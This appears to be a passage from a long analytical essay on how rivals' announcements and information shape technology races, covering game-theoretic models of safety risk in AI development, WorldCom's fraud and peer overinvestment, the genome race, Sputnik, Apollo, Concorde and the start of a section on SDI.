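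With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead. This is just enough risk to make overtaking unattractive to the other team.

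The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about either team's capability, including their own. In the second row, publishing both capabilities doubles the risk compared with each team knowing only its own. If capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, but if they are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, which is much more common. In the third row, where the teams mind losing less, publishing capabilities makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to knowing nothing about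 their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

The highest score always wins in this model, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their two players are states, and a state's performance is k = x − s, as before, but its chance of winning is now

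P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 95 percent when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

When m is low, cutting corners on safety hardly improves a state's chances, so both states stay safe whatever they know about each other. As m rises, the race usually becomes more dangerous. At first, private capabilities make it more dangerous than public ones, because a state that knows it is weak may take large risks when it doesn't know how strong its rival is. Public information becomes more dangerous only when leads are very decisive and enmity is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this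 switch happens when m is 6. This suggests that honest information about a rival does the most good early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work.

States in these models may lack information about a rival, but they never hold mistaken beliefs about it. The version without luck can still be used to work out what a mistake would do. Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and A leads by 0.9, which is enough for it to take full precautions. If A overestimates B and thinks the lead is only 0.45, it halves its precautions and runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, although it would have won with full precautions. Now suppose that A's lead really is 0.45 but A underestimates B and thinks it is 0.9. A takes full precautions, and B, if it knows the truth, can win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.55, which creates a 45 percent risk of disaster. Had A known its true lead, it would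 have won, with a risk of 50 percent. Underestimating B therefore harms A mainly by losing it the race, while making the world as a whole slightly safer.

### Khrushchev's missiles

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of a bluff that backfired. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to the paper, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete and would accept their foreign policy demands. That hope would have been reasonable if the Americans could have seen a large Soviet lead for themselves, but they could see very little. They feared that they were weaker than a rival whose strength they didn't know. The model predicts that a state in this position will take risks, and the Americans hurried to build missiles of their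 own.

American officials believed the bluff and could not check it in time, so it met two of the conditions for success, but it produced the wrong reaction. It is less clear how much it added to American spending. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that the United States had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. But it had only about 40 in 1961, when its own intelligence estimate showed that there was no gap, so it built well over nine tenths of the force after that. Missiles take years to order and build, so the fear of a gap may still have influenced some of the later ones, but it can't account for the whole buildup.

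In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use South Africa as an example of a secret weapons programme that did not start a race. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but no rival started a race because none knew how far the programme had got. This is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, since South Africa's neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb anyway. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also caution readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

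### WorldCom

The American telecommunications company WorldCom misled its competitors about the size of a market and the profits they could make in it. In the late 1990s, executives at its internet subsidiary, UUNET, claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T's laboratories, estimated that traffic was only doubling about once a year. WorldCom also falsified its accounts, and later admitted that it had overstated its earnings by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002.

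AT&T's managers studied these results closely. Beatty and colleagues cite Charles Noski, a former vice chairman, who recalled that WorldCom's success baffled them and described discussions about spending $2 billion to $4 billion on better systems. The Eastern Management Group, a consultancy, argued that WorldCom's projections had led other carriers to misallocate a substantial part of the $90 billion they invested. Much of this comes from a 2003 case study by the economist Gregory Sidak, who concluded that the false traffic reports and false accounts had both encouraged overinvestment.

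WorldCom's accounts were believable, as costly signals usually are, because falsifying accounts is a crime and most large companies don't do it. Even so, the testimony comes from people who had losses to explain after the fraud became public. The false accounts also cannot have started the boom, because they began only in 1999, and annual investment in telecommunications infrastructure more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. The traffic claims are a more plausible cause because they were older. But AT&T employed two of the people who had shown that these claims were wrong, so any spending it based on them would count as overinvestment judged by what its own employees knew, much as in the missile gap.

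### Investment during other frauds

Beatty and her co-authors tested whether competitors had reacted in the same way to other frauds. They took 35 Fortune 500 companies, each in a different industry, that American regulators had accused of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2009. They compared 2,305 competitors in the same narrow industries with firms in neighbouring industries, before and during each fraud. Any increase caused by a general boom should have appeared in both groups.

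In the first and second years after a fraud began, competitors' capital expenditure was about 20 percent higher than before, relative to the comparison firms. There was no significant increase in the year before the fraud or the year it started, and the difference disappeared after the fraud ended. Competitors' investment rose by a further 32 percent of its earlier level when the overstatement was in the top third of the sample rather than the bottom third. The 2013 article by Beatty and colleagues reports the same pattern.

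Only frauds that inflated revenue had this effect. This fits the contest model, in which A's view of the prize usually matters more than B's budget, because high revenue at one company suggests that customers want more of what the whole industry sells. Executives at the competing firms also bought more of their own companies' shares during the frauds, which suggests they believed in the boom and weren't just copying a leader to look busy.

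Competitors also raised their capital expenditure in 34 episodes when a very large company's revenue had really jumped. They seem to have been following the industry leader by habit, which is sensible as long as leaders' reports are mostly true. Firms that invested more before a fraud tended to have higher cash flow for at least the next three years, but this relationship disappeared for investments that competitors made during a fraud. That is fairly good evidence that these competitors invested too much, or in the wrong things.

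These figures cover buildings and equipment, not research. Beatty and colleagues left research and development out of their main measure because many of the firms did not report it separately. They note that including it where they could did not change the results, but this doesn't show what happened to research spending on its own.

Li (2016), in *Do False Financial Statements Distort Peer Firms' Decisions?*, studied a larger set of companies that had faced enforcement action for misstated accounts, not only those in famous scandals. She found that competitors' decisions on research, advertising and prices were distorted too. The distortion was smaller for large competitors and those with more capable managers, and larger when many analysts followed the misstating company. An earlier version, *Do False Financial Statements Lead Peer Firms to Make Distorted Real Decisions?*, found that competitors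 spent unexpectedly large amounts on research and earned unexpectedly low gross profits.

Li did not test whether the extra research was worth its cost. Lao and Yi (2019) came closer to testing this in *Financial misreporting and peer firms' operational efficiency*, using 45,856 yearly observations of firms from 2000 to 2015. They found that after a competitor misreported its results, other firms earned less revenue for each dollar they put in and for each dollar of research. The decline was greatest among firms that had been doing well. It was much smaller among weaker firms, and Lao and Yi suggest that the apparent competition may have pushed these firms to become more efficient.

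Lower revenue per dollar doesn't prove that a firm spent too much. In Lao and Yi's example of their measure, one firm spends $10 on advertising and sells $100 of goods, while another spends $20 and sells $150, so the second is less efficient. But if a single firm raised its spending from $10 to $20 and got those results, the extra $10 would have brought in $50 of sales, which could easily be worthwhile. Almost any expansion lowers the average return, because firms tend to take the best opportunities first. The evidence that firms respond to false good news is therefore clearer than the evidence that they respond too much.

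Some matching of competitors' research spending seems to be useful. Machokoto, Gyimah and Ntim (2020) studied 4,545 American firms between 1968 and 2018 and found that their research spending followed that of their peers, especially in competitive markets. Firms that did this moderately tended to have a higher value than those that did it very little or a great deal.

### The race for the human genome

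Celera Genomics, the company that challenged the public Human Genome Project, did roughly what it had said it would. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced that their new company would sequence the human genome within three years, for a few hundred million dollars. Rivals had good reason to believe the budget, since Perkin-Elmer was investing its own money and made the sequencing machines the plan relied on. They already knew that the genome was valuable, but they doubted the method. Celera planned to break the whole genome into small fragments, sequence them and reassemble them by computer, and several scientists in the public project expected the result to be full of gaps.

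Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, announced another £110 million over seven years, which allowed the centre to take on a third of the genome instead of a sixth. John Sulston, who directed the centre, recalled in his memoir *The Common Thread* that it had already applied for the increase. Venter's announcement therefore can't have prompted the plan, though it may have made the decision easier or the sum larger.

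American public spending on the project hardly departed from its earlier path after a competitor appeared in 1998. According to the US Department of Energy's published budget table, spending rose from about $190 million in 1994 to $304 million in 1998, or 12 percent a year. It then rose 9 percent a year, to $361 million in 2000.

The schedule and the division of the money changed much more. The project's leaders moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000, and the National Institutes of Health awarded $81.6 million to three large laboratories to produce it. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project declared the sequence finished in April 2003, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with a planned $3 billion.

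This resembles Lee and Wilde's race, in which a laboratory works faster when its rival does, without necessarily spending more in total. The comparison isn't exact, because sequencing was becoming cheaper anyway, so the project would probably have saved money without Celera. But the public funders don't seem to have spent a large sum only because of the announcement.

Two groups sequenced the same genome, so some of the work was certainly duplicated. In return, the public got the data sooner and without restrictions. The public project released new sequence within about a day, while Celera charged companies for access to its data and limited how they could use it. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes Celera had sequenced first attracted 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development than comparable genes in the public domain, even though Celera's restrictions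 lasted two years at most. If the public project had kept to its 2005 date, Celera would probably have controlled more genes for longer. Free access was one of the public funders' main aims, so I think speeding up was worthwhile by their own standards.

The public project's response to Celera's announcement both helped and hurt the company. Celera used the project's data to assemble its own draft, and its parent company sold sequencing machines to the public laboratories. But the free sequence competed with the database Celera wanted to sell, and in 2002 the company turned to developing drugs.

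## How governments answered Sputnik, Apollo and Concorde

When Celera challenged the Human Genome Project, the public laboratories risked losing credit and control over data. A government that falls behind in weapons may fear losing a war, and no court can hold its rival to a promise of restraint. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of what follows. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even when it has no wish to attack them. The others then arm too, and everyone may end up spending more without being any safer.

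Jervis's clearest illustration is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A line to the region of Seistan would give Britain a defensive advantage if Britain alone built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if Russia alone did. If both built lines, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent "a good deal of money" to be no better off. The memorandum's author still favoured building, because two railways were much better for Britain than a Russian one alone. Jervis points out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

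The dilemma is worst when a state cannot survive a setback. A state that can survive one has less reason to react to the first sign of trouble, because it can wait to see what its rival does. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, Americans disagreed about whether the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought it could, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

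Military planners also tend to prepare for something worse than they expect. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as American defence secretary, said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". By his count, the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Some of the difference was needed so that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack, but the margin was deliberately generous. In December 1962, according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that. This was more than a year after American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, so a planner can buy too much even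 without overestimating a rival.

Some people gain from threat inflation, which means presenting a rival's programme as larger or closer to success than the evidence warrants. They can do this without lying. During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, produced the highest estimates of Soviet ones. The Army and the Navy, whose doubts proved right, competed with the Air Force for money, so they also stood to gain from their estimates. Soviet weapons designers later used Reagan's missile-defence plan to argue for their own projects, and American AI companies have invoked China in a similar way.

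Prestige gives governments another reason to spend, separate from danger. In 1958 the president's science advisers listed it as one of four reasons for an American space programme, in a statement reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*. The National Security Council's *US Policy on Outer Space* observed that people had so far judged activity in space by comparing Soviet and American feats. When most of the prestige goes to whoever is first, succeeding slightly later may be worth very little, so the contest is closer to one that the bigger spender always wins.

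### Whether arms spending follows the rival

In the same 1967 speech, McNamara said that a build-up of nuclear forces on one side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He blamed this "action-reaction phenomenon" for the arms race and used it to explain why the United States would not build a heavy missile defence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he expected the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to cancel any advantage from such a defence. He still announced a smaller system directed at China.

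The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought this theory was badly wrong. Its supporters claimed that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet plans and then armed against the exaggerated threat. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the first half of this claim against 51 ranges that defence secretaries predicted for Soviet missile and bomber numbers between 1962 and 1971. The midpoint was too high only twice, and in 42 cases even the top of the range was below the number the Soviet Union eventually deployed. For intercontinental missiles, the actual increase averaged three times the midpoint of the predicted increase.

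Wohlstetter also denied that a larger threat must lead to a larger response. If a state expects its rival to do a great deal, responding may look futile, as it did to McNamara when he rejected the heavy missile defence. Underestimating a rival can instead encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States began building expensive defences against bombers, partly because its planners assumed that they would not face intercontinental missiles before the late 1960s. This is another form of the inverted U in Tullock's contest, since how a state should react depends on whether more spending would still help it.

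His second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), reports that annual American spending on strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, fell from well over $19 billion in the peak years of the late 1950s and early 1960s to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the weapons had also fallen. Wohlstetter suspected that people thought spending was spiralling because they noticed each new weapon and overlooked the older ones that the services were retiring.

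These figures refute the claim that the United States always overestimated its rival, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that it reacted to that rival. The predictions begin in 1962, so they leave out the missile gap, which Wohlstetter treats as a brief exception. The years of highest spending, 1956 to 1961, were also the years when Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles. Even if Americans underestimated the Soviet build-up in the 1960s, that build-up could still have been a reply to the thousand missiles that the United States was installing at the time.

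Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 with the article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) that he attacked the idea that a lead in nuclear weapons was worth having and did not dispute the statistics. He also had a good example of action and reaction. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to build missile defences. The United States responded with its own defences and with missiles that carried several warheads and could overwhelm the Soviet defences. The Soviet Union then developed similar missiles.

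The argument has never quite ended. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, remarked that the Soviets built up whether the Americans did or not, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived Wohlstetter's case in a study. Historians have meanwhile moved away from explaining arms races by misperception. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* describes several naval races, including the one between Britain and Germany before 1914, as calculated contests between a weaker challenger and a stronger state defending its position. The evidence from both sides seems to best support the view that a rival's programme often influences which weapons a government buys but is much less closely tied to its total spending.

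### A satellite announced and a satellite launched

Soviet sources raised the prospect of a satellite three times in 1955. In January, Radio Moscow said a launch could be expected fairly soon, according to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*. In April, a Moscow newspaper reported that the Academy of Sciences had set up a commission on space travel. In August, the commission's chairman, Leonid Sedov, told journalists in Copenhagen that a satellite would be possible within two years.

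The April report caused a stir in the American press and caught the CIA's attention, although the commission had no authority to build anything and the Soviet Union had no satellite plan at the time. In *Sputnik remembered*, Siddiqi (2017), a historian of the Soviet space programme, considers the resulting anxiety one factor in Eisenhower's decision to launch an American satellite, but not the main one. American officials wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space and worried that this would violate its sovereignty. A small scientific satellite passing over every country during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 would set a useful precedent for such flights.

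Some US officials did see a race to launch a satellite. Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to the president, warned in a letter attached to the National Security Council's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955) that the United States must not lose because so much prestige was at stake. The government's choices suggest that few of his colleagues felt the same urgency. It budgeted $20 million for the project, called Vanguard, and required that it not interfere with missile development. A committee then chose a rocket that existed only on paper over an Army missile much closer to being ready.

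Sedov's statement in August changed little. "Hardly anyone paid attention", Time later wrote, and according to NASA's *Vanguard*, most Americans soon forgot even their own government's satellite. Vanguard's cost had risen to $110 million by April 1957, but NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* describes Eisenhower as annoyed by the overrun rather than hurrying to win. He complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" their instruments, but reluctantly agreed to continue because the United States had publicly committed itself to launching a satellite.

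American officials had heard the Soviet claim and thought it plausible, but they kept to their plans even though they could easily have afforded a faster project. The South China Morning Post reports that the CIA predicted in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by 1958, and that it returned to the subject in March 1957. In July 1957 it warned that a launch might come as early as September.

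The American announcement of July 1955 had a greater effect in Moscow. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, had been asking for a satellite for years but had been allowed little more than preliminary research. The announcement gave him a competitor and a deadline. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes how Korolev told Soviet scientists a month later that he could launch before the Geophysical Year began. An artillery officer objected that satellites should wait until the missile had been tested, but the head of the commission that ran the defence industry approved a modest programme.

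Sputnik is a clear case of a rival's announcement changing what a government did. The response cost little because the expensive part, the rocket, was already being developed as a weapon. When the planned satellite, a laboratory weighing more than a tonne, fell behind schedule, Korolev mistook an American missile test for a failed attempt to reach orbit. Afraid of losing, he proposed and prepared two simple satellites instead. The first, Sputnik, weighed 84 kilograms and went into orbit on 4 October 1957.

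### What the United States bought after Sputnik

Eisenhower's officials saw some advantage in the launch. Sputnik had crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* recounts that Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the president on 8 October that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn" by establishing freedom of space. The public was more alarmed. In November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and in December a Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press.

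In November 1957, soon after Sputnik's launch, the Gaither committee, which Eisenhower had appointed before the launch, recommended that the government spend an additional $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on nuclear fallout shelters. The whole defence budget was about $40 billion a year. Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme and most of the rest, and asked Congress for just over $1 billion in extra defence money for the current year. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, which made it harder for opponents to accuse him of not understanding war.

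Funding for civilian science grew much more. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, rose from $40 million in the financial year of Sputnik's launch to $134 million in the next. In 1958 Congress passed a law that provided about $1 billion for education, mainly in science, mathematics and languages. Congress also created NASA, whose budget reached $964 million in 1961. Its predecessor, an aeronautics agency, had received about $117 million in 1958. But NASA took over Vanguard and several military projects along with their staff, so part of the increase was existing spending transferred from elsewhere.

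Total federal funding for research and development changed much less abruptly. The figures below are National Science Foundation estimates, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Federally funded R&D | Average yearly rise since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | about $2.8 billion | |
| 1957 | about $6.2 billion | about $0.85 billion |
| 1960 | about $8.9 billion | about $0.9 billion |
| 1964 | about $12.8 billion | about $1 billion |

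Federal research spending grew by almost the same dollar amount each year in the three years after Sputnik as in the four years before it, and its percentage growth rate fell. Missile development accounted for much of the earlier growth and might have levelled off without Sputnik, so even the steady growth after 1957 may have been partly due to the launch. The large jump people often associate with Sputnik is easier to see in the spending of particular agencies than in the total.

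Missiles are the most likely place to find waste. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961 or 1962. Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the number in 1961 at four. The declassified summary of the September 1961 estimate gave 10 to 25 launchers, still a small fraction of 500. Wohlstetter adds that the Americans underestimated Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as they overestimated the intercontinental ones, so they were wrong mainly about which targets the Soviet Union had put first.

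Some weapons that the United States hurried into service were soon obsolete. Two months after Sputnik, it persuaded its NATO allies to accept medium-range missiles in Europe. The Jupiter missiles sent to Turkey were based above ground, where they were vulnerable, and became operational only around 1962, when better missiles were already arriving. The United States removed them in 1963 as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. The first two types of American intercontinental missile, Atlas and Titan I, had left service by 1965. Atlas arguably filled a gap until something better was ready, but Titan I entered service in 1962, after the government knew that the Soviet Union had no lead.

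The size of the Minuteman force that followed, a thousand missiles, depended more on the Air Force and its supporters in Congress than on anything the Soviet Union was doing. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but the journalist David Halberstam reported that White House staff thought 450 missiles would be enough. According to Halberstam, McNamara didn't dispute this but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If the story is accurate, the government bought about twice as many missiles as its own advisers thought necessary.

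The best investment of the period may have been the reconnaissance satellite Corona, which Eisenhower approved in February 1958 as a faster version of an existing Air Force project. It returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and over the following year its pictures did much to disprove the supposed missile gap. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, created in 1958, later funded the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Nobody planned the Arpanet as a response to Sputnik, but funding general research can bring unplanned benefits that funding a particular missile rarely does.

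### The Soviet reply to Apollo

On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He was responding to a Soviet demonstration six weeks earlier, when Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy's advisers had looked for a goal distant enough that the Soviet lead in rockets would no longer matter. The Moon suited them because neither side had a rocket that could take people there.

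Soviet leaders did not order a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Their secret decree called for a landing that they hoped to achieve in 1967 or 1968. They had approved early work on a very large rocket, the N1, in 1960, before the speech, but mainly for military and general purposes. By the time of the decree, NASA's annual budget had grown from under $1 billion to more than $5 billion, and its early Saturn rockets were flying. It is therefore hard to see the decree as a response to Kennedy's words alone, because by then anyone could check the spending and the rockets.

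Apollo cost about $25 billion. The Soviet landing programme had cost about 3.6 billion roubles by the beginning of 1973, including 2.4 billion for the N1. The total was $4 billion at the official exchange rate of the 1960s, roughly a sixth of Apollo's cost, although official Soviet exchange rates are a poor measure of real costs.

Whether this was too much depends on what being first was worth. In Tullock's contest, a rival facing a budget of 25 should spend nothing if it values the prize at 25, about 4 if it values it at 34, and 25 if it values it at 100. At 34, it would have about a one in seven chance of winning, and its expected winnings would barely exceed its spending. But in the model, both sides start together. A rival that starts three years late and spends a sixth as much has a worse chance than one in seven, so the Soviet budget makes sense only if leaders also wanted the rocket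 for other purposes or didn't realise how far behind they were.

The Soviet designers of the N1 were short of time and money, so they never built a stand on which they could fire all 30 of its first-stage engines together on the ground. The Americans did test-fire the first stage of the Saturn V, the Apollo Moon rocket. All four N1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed in less than two minutes. The second, in July 1969, destroyed the launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. Cutting a budget by skipping tests can reduce the chance of success by a larger proportion than it reduces spending.

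Divided effort made the Soviet programme's problems worse. Korolev had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, over which fuel to use, so he turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer with much less experience of rockets. The 1964 decree gave the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to his competitor Vladimir Chelomei, who was building his own large rocket. In the United States, contractors competed for parts of Apollo, but NASA chose and funded a single design. Korolev died in January 1966, and no other designer had enough standing to hold the Soviet project together.

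The main fault of the Soviet programme up to 1969 was therefore partial commitment, not overspending. If Soviet leaders badly wanted to be first, they started too late, spent too little and divided what they did spend. Otherwise, they would have done better to stay out of the race, as Khrushchev had claimed in October 1963 that they were doing. Instead, they took on most of the expense of a serious attempt with very little chance of success.

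Soviet spending on the Moon programme after Apollo 11 is harder to defend. The Americans had already landed first, yet the Soviet Union kept working on the N1 rocket until 1974, partly in the hope of longer stays on the Moon. Some of the investment proved useful. Chelomei's Proton rocket launched satellites and space stations for decades, and the Soyuz spacecraft, originally part of the Moon plans, still carries crews into orbit. American companies bought some of Kuznetsov's leftover engines in the 1990s.

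Apollo was a poor way to exhaust the Soviet Union, since the United States spent about six dollars for every dollar the Soviets spent in response, based on the figures above. The United States gained from the programme because it won a prize it wanted.

### The American supersonic airliner

In November 1962 the British and French governments signed an agreement to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. They expected its development to cost £150 million to £170 million. Concorde put the Americans at risk of coming second, though it did not give them the idea. American officials had been studying a supersonic airliner since 1961 under Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, and a Soviet design was already under way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Supersonic Transport*, Kennedy was anxious for the United States not to trail Europe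 again, as it had with the first jet airliners.

Officials argued about this for months beforehand. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the project records that in March 1963 diplomats asked American ambassadors how a supersonic airliner would affect the country's image. George Kennan, the ambassador to Yugoslavia, replied that competition with the Soviet Union should not look like "some sort of sporting contest" and that crossing the Atlantic in two hours instead of six was of "supreme unimportance". In April the department concluded that the United States should aim for a safe and profitable aircraft and not shorten the schedule merely to win a race. Halaby and officials at the Treasury wanted to move faster. Halaby wrote that without an American aircraft, the world would presume the country lacked the technology and money to compete.

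On 4 June, Juan Trippe, the president of Pan American World Airways, announced that Pan Am was taking options on six Concordes. Kennedy discussed the news by telephone that day with his treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon (JFK Library, *Telephone Recordings*, 1963). One worry, according to HistoryNet, was that dollars would leave the country if American airlines bought European aircraft. The next day Kennedy committed the United States to building a better airliner than any other country's. In private he said of the French president, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle." Time reported that the commitment to build the airliner was not in the text of the speech issued the day before, and thought that Trippe's order had obviously triggered Kennedy's timing.

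The options Trippe announced reserved Pan Am a place in the queue for Concorde without obliging it to buy, so the announcement was weaker evidence of airline demand than it seemed. Pan Am had little to lose by taking six options, and it stood to gain if the news frightened the US government into paying for an American alternative. It later reserved places for the American aircraft too, and gave up its Concorde options in 1973.

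The United States responded to Concorde by specifying a much larger and faster aircraft, which would carry 300 passengers at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound. Concorde's designers had chosen a speed at which they could still build mostly in aluminium. A faster aircraft would get hotter and need titanium, which was more expensive and harder to work. Burleigh, in *Delta Wings & Supersonic Dreams*, argues that the government chose Boeing's overambitious design, with wings that swung back in flight, over more moderate ones because it wanted to beat Concorde on every measure. Boeing found the swing-wing mechanism too heavy and abandoned it in 1968.

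Two financial advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, had specifically warned the government about this. Kennedy had asked them to examine the programme, and in December 1963 they recommended going ahead because staying out could damage the American aircraft industry. But they called it "dangerous, technically and economically" to tie the schedule to Concorde's. They expected a superior aircraft to capture most of the market even if it arrived two or three years later, which in Jervis's terms meant that the United States could safely wait.

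President Johnson took some of this advice. He slowed the programme and put McNamara, who was sceptical, in charge of a committee to review it. The economic case then got worse. A supersonic aircraft makes a loud boom along its whole path, and economists advising the government warned that a ban on such flights over land would leave only the ocean routes and far fewer sales. In 1969 most members of a committee President Nixon convened opposed continuing. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

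Congress refused further money for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against funding it. Boeing was then building two prototypes, neither of which ever flew. Kennedy had promised in 1963 that the government would contribute no more than $750 million, but it spent about $1 billion, including the cost of closing the project down.

Of the three cases, the American response to Concorde comes closest to overinvestment by the responder's own standards. Kennedy believed the announcement, his timing shows that he was reacting to it, and people inside the government told him and his successors why they should not hurry. Still, only part of the $1 billion counts as excess. Halaby's study began before the Concorde agreement, and some kind of American programme would probably have gone ahead without it. Two independent advisers also supported building the aircraft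 in 1963, so the decision to start was defensible at the time. The waste came mainly from trying to outdo Concorde on every measure and from continuing to spend after the government's own reviewers had turned against the project.

### Who could stop

The announcements of Apollo and Concorde were both credible. The money going into Apollo made it increasingly clear that the Americans would try to reach the Moon and had a good chance of getting there. The Concorde agreement made it almost certain that Britain and France would build an airliner, because it had no clause allowing either to withdraw. But it gave no indication of whether the aircraft would make money, which the United States needed to know before joining in. Outsiders could see no money or hardware behind the Soviet satellite announcements of 1955, which drew almost no response until a satellite was in orbit.

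In each case the people urging a response would have run it or profited from it. The Air Force wanted missiles, Korolev and Chelomei each wanted to go to the Moon, and Halaby's agency was in charge of the supersonic airliner. But such people had also pressed for money in 1955 and 1956, and Eisenhower gave them little. Before Sputnik, no event had frightened the public enough to weaken the officials who wanted to refuse them.

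Programmes were easiest to stop where many people could object in public. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner included economists, environmental groups and householders who didn't want to live under sonic booms, and they only had to win one vote in Congress on the annual budget. The Soviet Moon programme was secret, so it faced no outside opposition and lasted until a small group of leaders lost patience in 1974. But secrecy made the retreat less embarrassing, because Soviet officials could deny for years that they had ever tried to land anyone on the Moon.

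Apollo was harder to abandon because Kennedy had promised it in public and set a date. In September 1963 he suggested to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union might go to the Moon together, and a month later Khrushchev said his country was not planning to send anyone. Congress trimmed NASA's budget request that year, but the agency's budget still rose from $3.7 billion to $5.1 billion.

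The British had even less freedom to withdraw. A new government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France could sue, and the project went on. Development cost more than £1 billion, and only fourteen aircraft entered airline service.

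## Whether the Strategic Defense Initiative made the Soviet Union overspend

Admirers of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) believe it drew the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford and so helped to bring down the Soviet state, even though it never produced a missile shield. By contrast, the United States went to the Moon because it wanted to be first, and any money the Soviet Union wasted in response was a side effect.

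President Reagan announced the plan, which critics soon named "Star Wars", in a speech on 23 March 1983, calling on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It had no design, budget or staff at the time. A study team spent the summer drawing up a five-year research plan costing $25 billion, according to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* by Yonas, who led the team's work on beam weapons and became SDI's first chief scientist. The team considered lasers in space, lasers on the ground and particle beams, and found that all of them needed major scientific advances. The research was meant to show whether a defence was worth building, so the decision to deploy one was years away.

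The strongest version of the claim appears in a Pentagon press article, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Lies, damn lies and statistics* (2004), which concluded that Soviet spending to keep up with the Americans "eventually broke their bank". The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote more cautiously in 1992 that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge".

### Making a rival pay

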